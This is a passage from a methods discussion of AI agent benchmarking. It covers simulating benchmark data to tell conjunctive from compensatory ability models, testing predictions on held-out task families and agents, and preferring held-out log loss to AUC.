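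The simulated data should have the same number of agents, tasks and runs as the real benchmark, the same gaps and the same Q-matrix. Repeated runs should agree as often as they do in the real data, and abilities should be realistically correlated. Tamano and colleagues used independent skills, which suited their purpose but would make the models look much easier to tell apart than they are for AI agents. In Burden and colleagues' competition, for example, agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 99%, and those that navigated well mostly saw well too.

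Suppose the comparison selects the conjunctive model in 60 of 100 simulations when that model is true, and in 35 of 100 when the compensatory model is true. Selecting the conjunctive model on the real data would then be only 1.7 times as likely if it is true as if the compensatory model is, which is weak evidence. The researcher can rerun the simulation with more single-component tasks, some agents with deliberately uneven abilities, or a checkpoint in every task, and see which addition best distinguishes the two models.

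This is cheap compared with running each agent repeatedly. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of evaluating one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so eight runs for each of 30 agents would cost $84,000 to $120,000.

### Score predictions for new families and new agents

Leaving out whole families of tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did, tests whether the ratings predict what agents will find hard. The latent difficulty u_j is unknown for a new task, so the second model has to average over its possible values. If u_j has a standard deviation of 2, a prediction of 73% for a task of typical difficulty becomes about 65% for a random task of the same length. For new tasks, the second model therefore reduces to a flatter curve of success probability against task length. The models with components can predict better only if the demand ratings contain information that human time does not.

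Leaving some agents out of the training data tests how abilities combine. Estimating a left-out agent's abilities requires some of its results, and it is best to use only those on single-component tasks, where the compensatory and conjunctive models agree. Both models can then predict the agent's results on composite tasks, and any difference between the two models' predictions comes mainly from the rule for combining abilities.

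An agent that puts a new scaffold around a familiar language model is only partly new. Ge and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 on unseen combinations of language model and scaffold, compared with 0.85 from each task's average success rate, but their training data already included each language model and scaffold in other combinations. A stricter test would leave out every agent that uses a given language model, and ideally those that use closely related models from the same developer.

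AUC should not be the main score, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If every task had 19 components, the product and the geometric mean would rank the tasks identically and have the same AUC. Yet for a task whose components are each at 0.95, the product gives a 0.38 chance of success and the geometric mean gives 0.95. The average of −log p, the held-out loss from the planning study, penalizes wrong probabilities even when the order is right.

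The researcher should compare the two models' losses family by family, and resample whole families and whole agents to estimate how much the difference varies. With thousands of runs, a small advantage can look precise even when it comes from two unusual families or from one agent with a single weakness.
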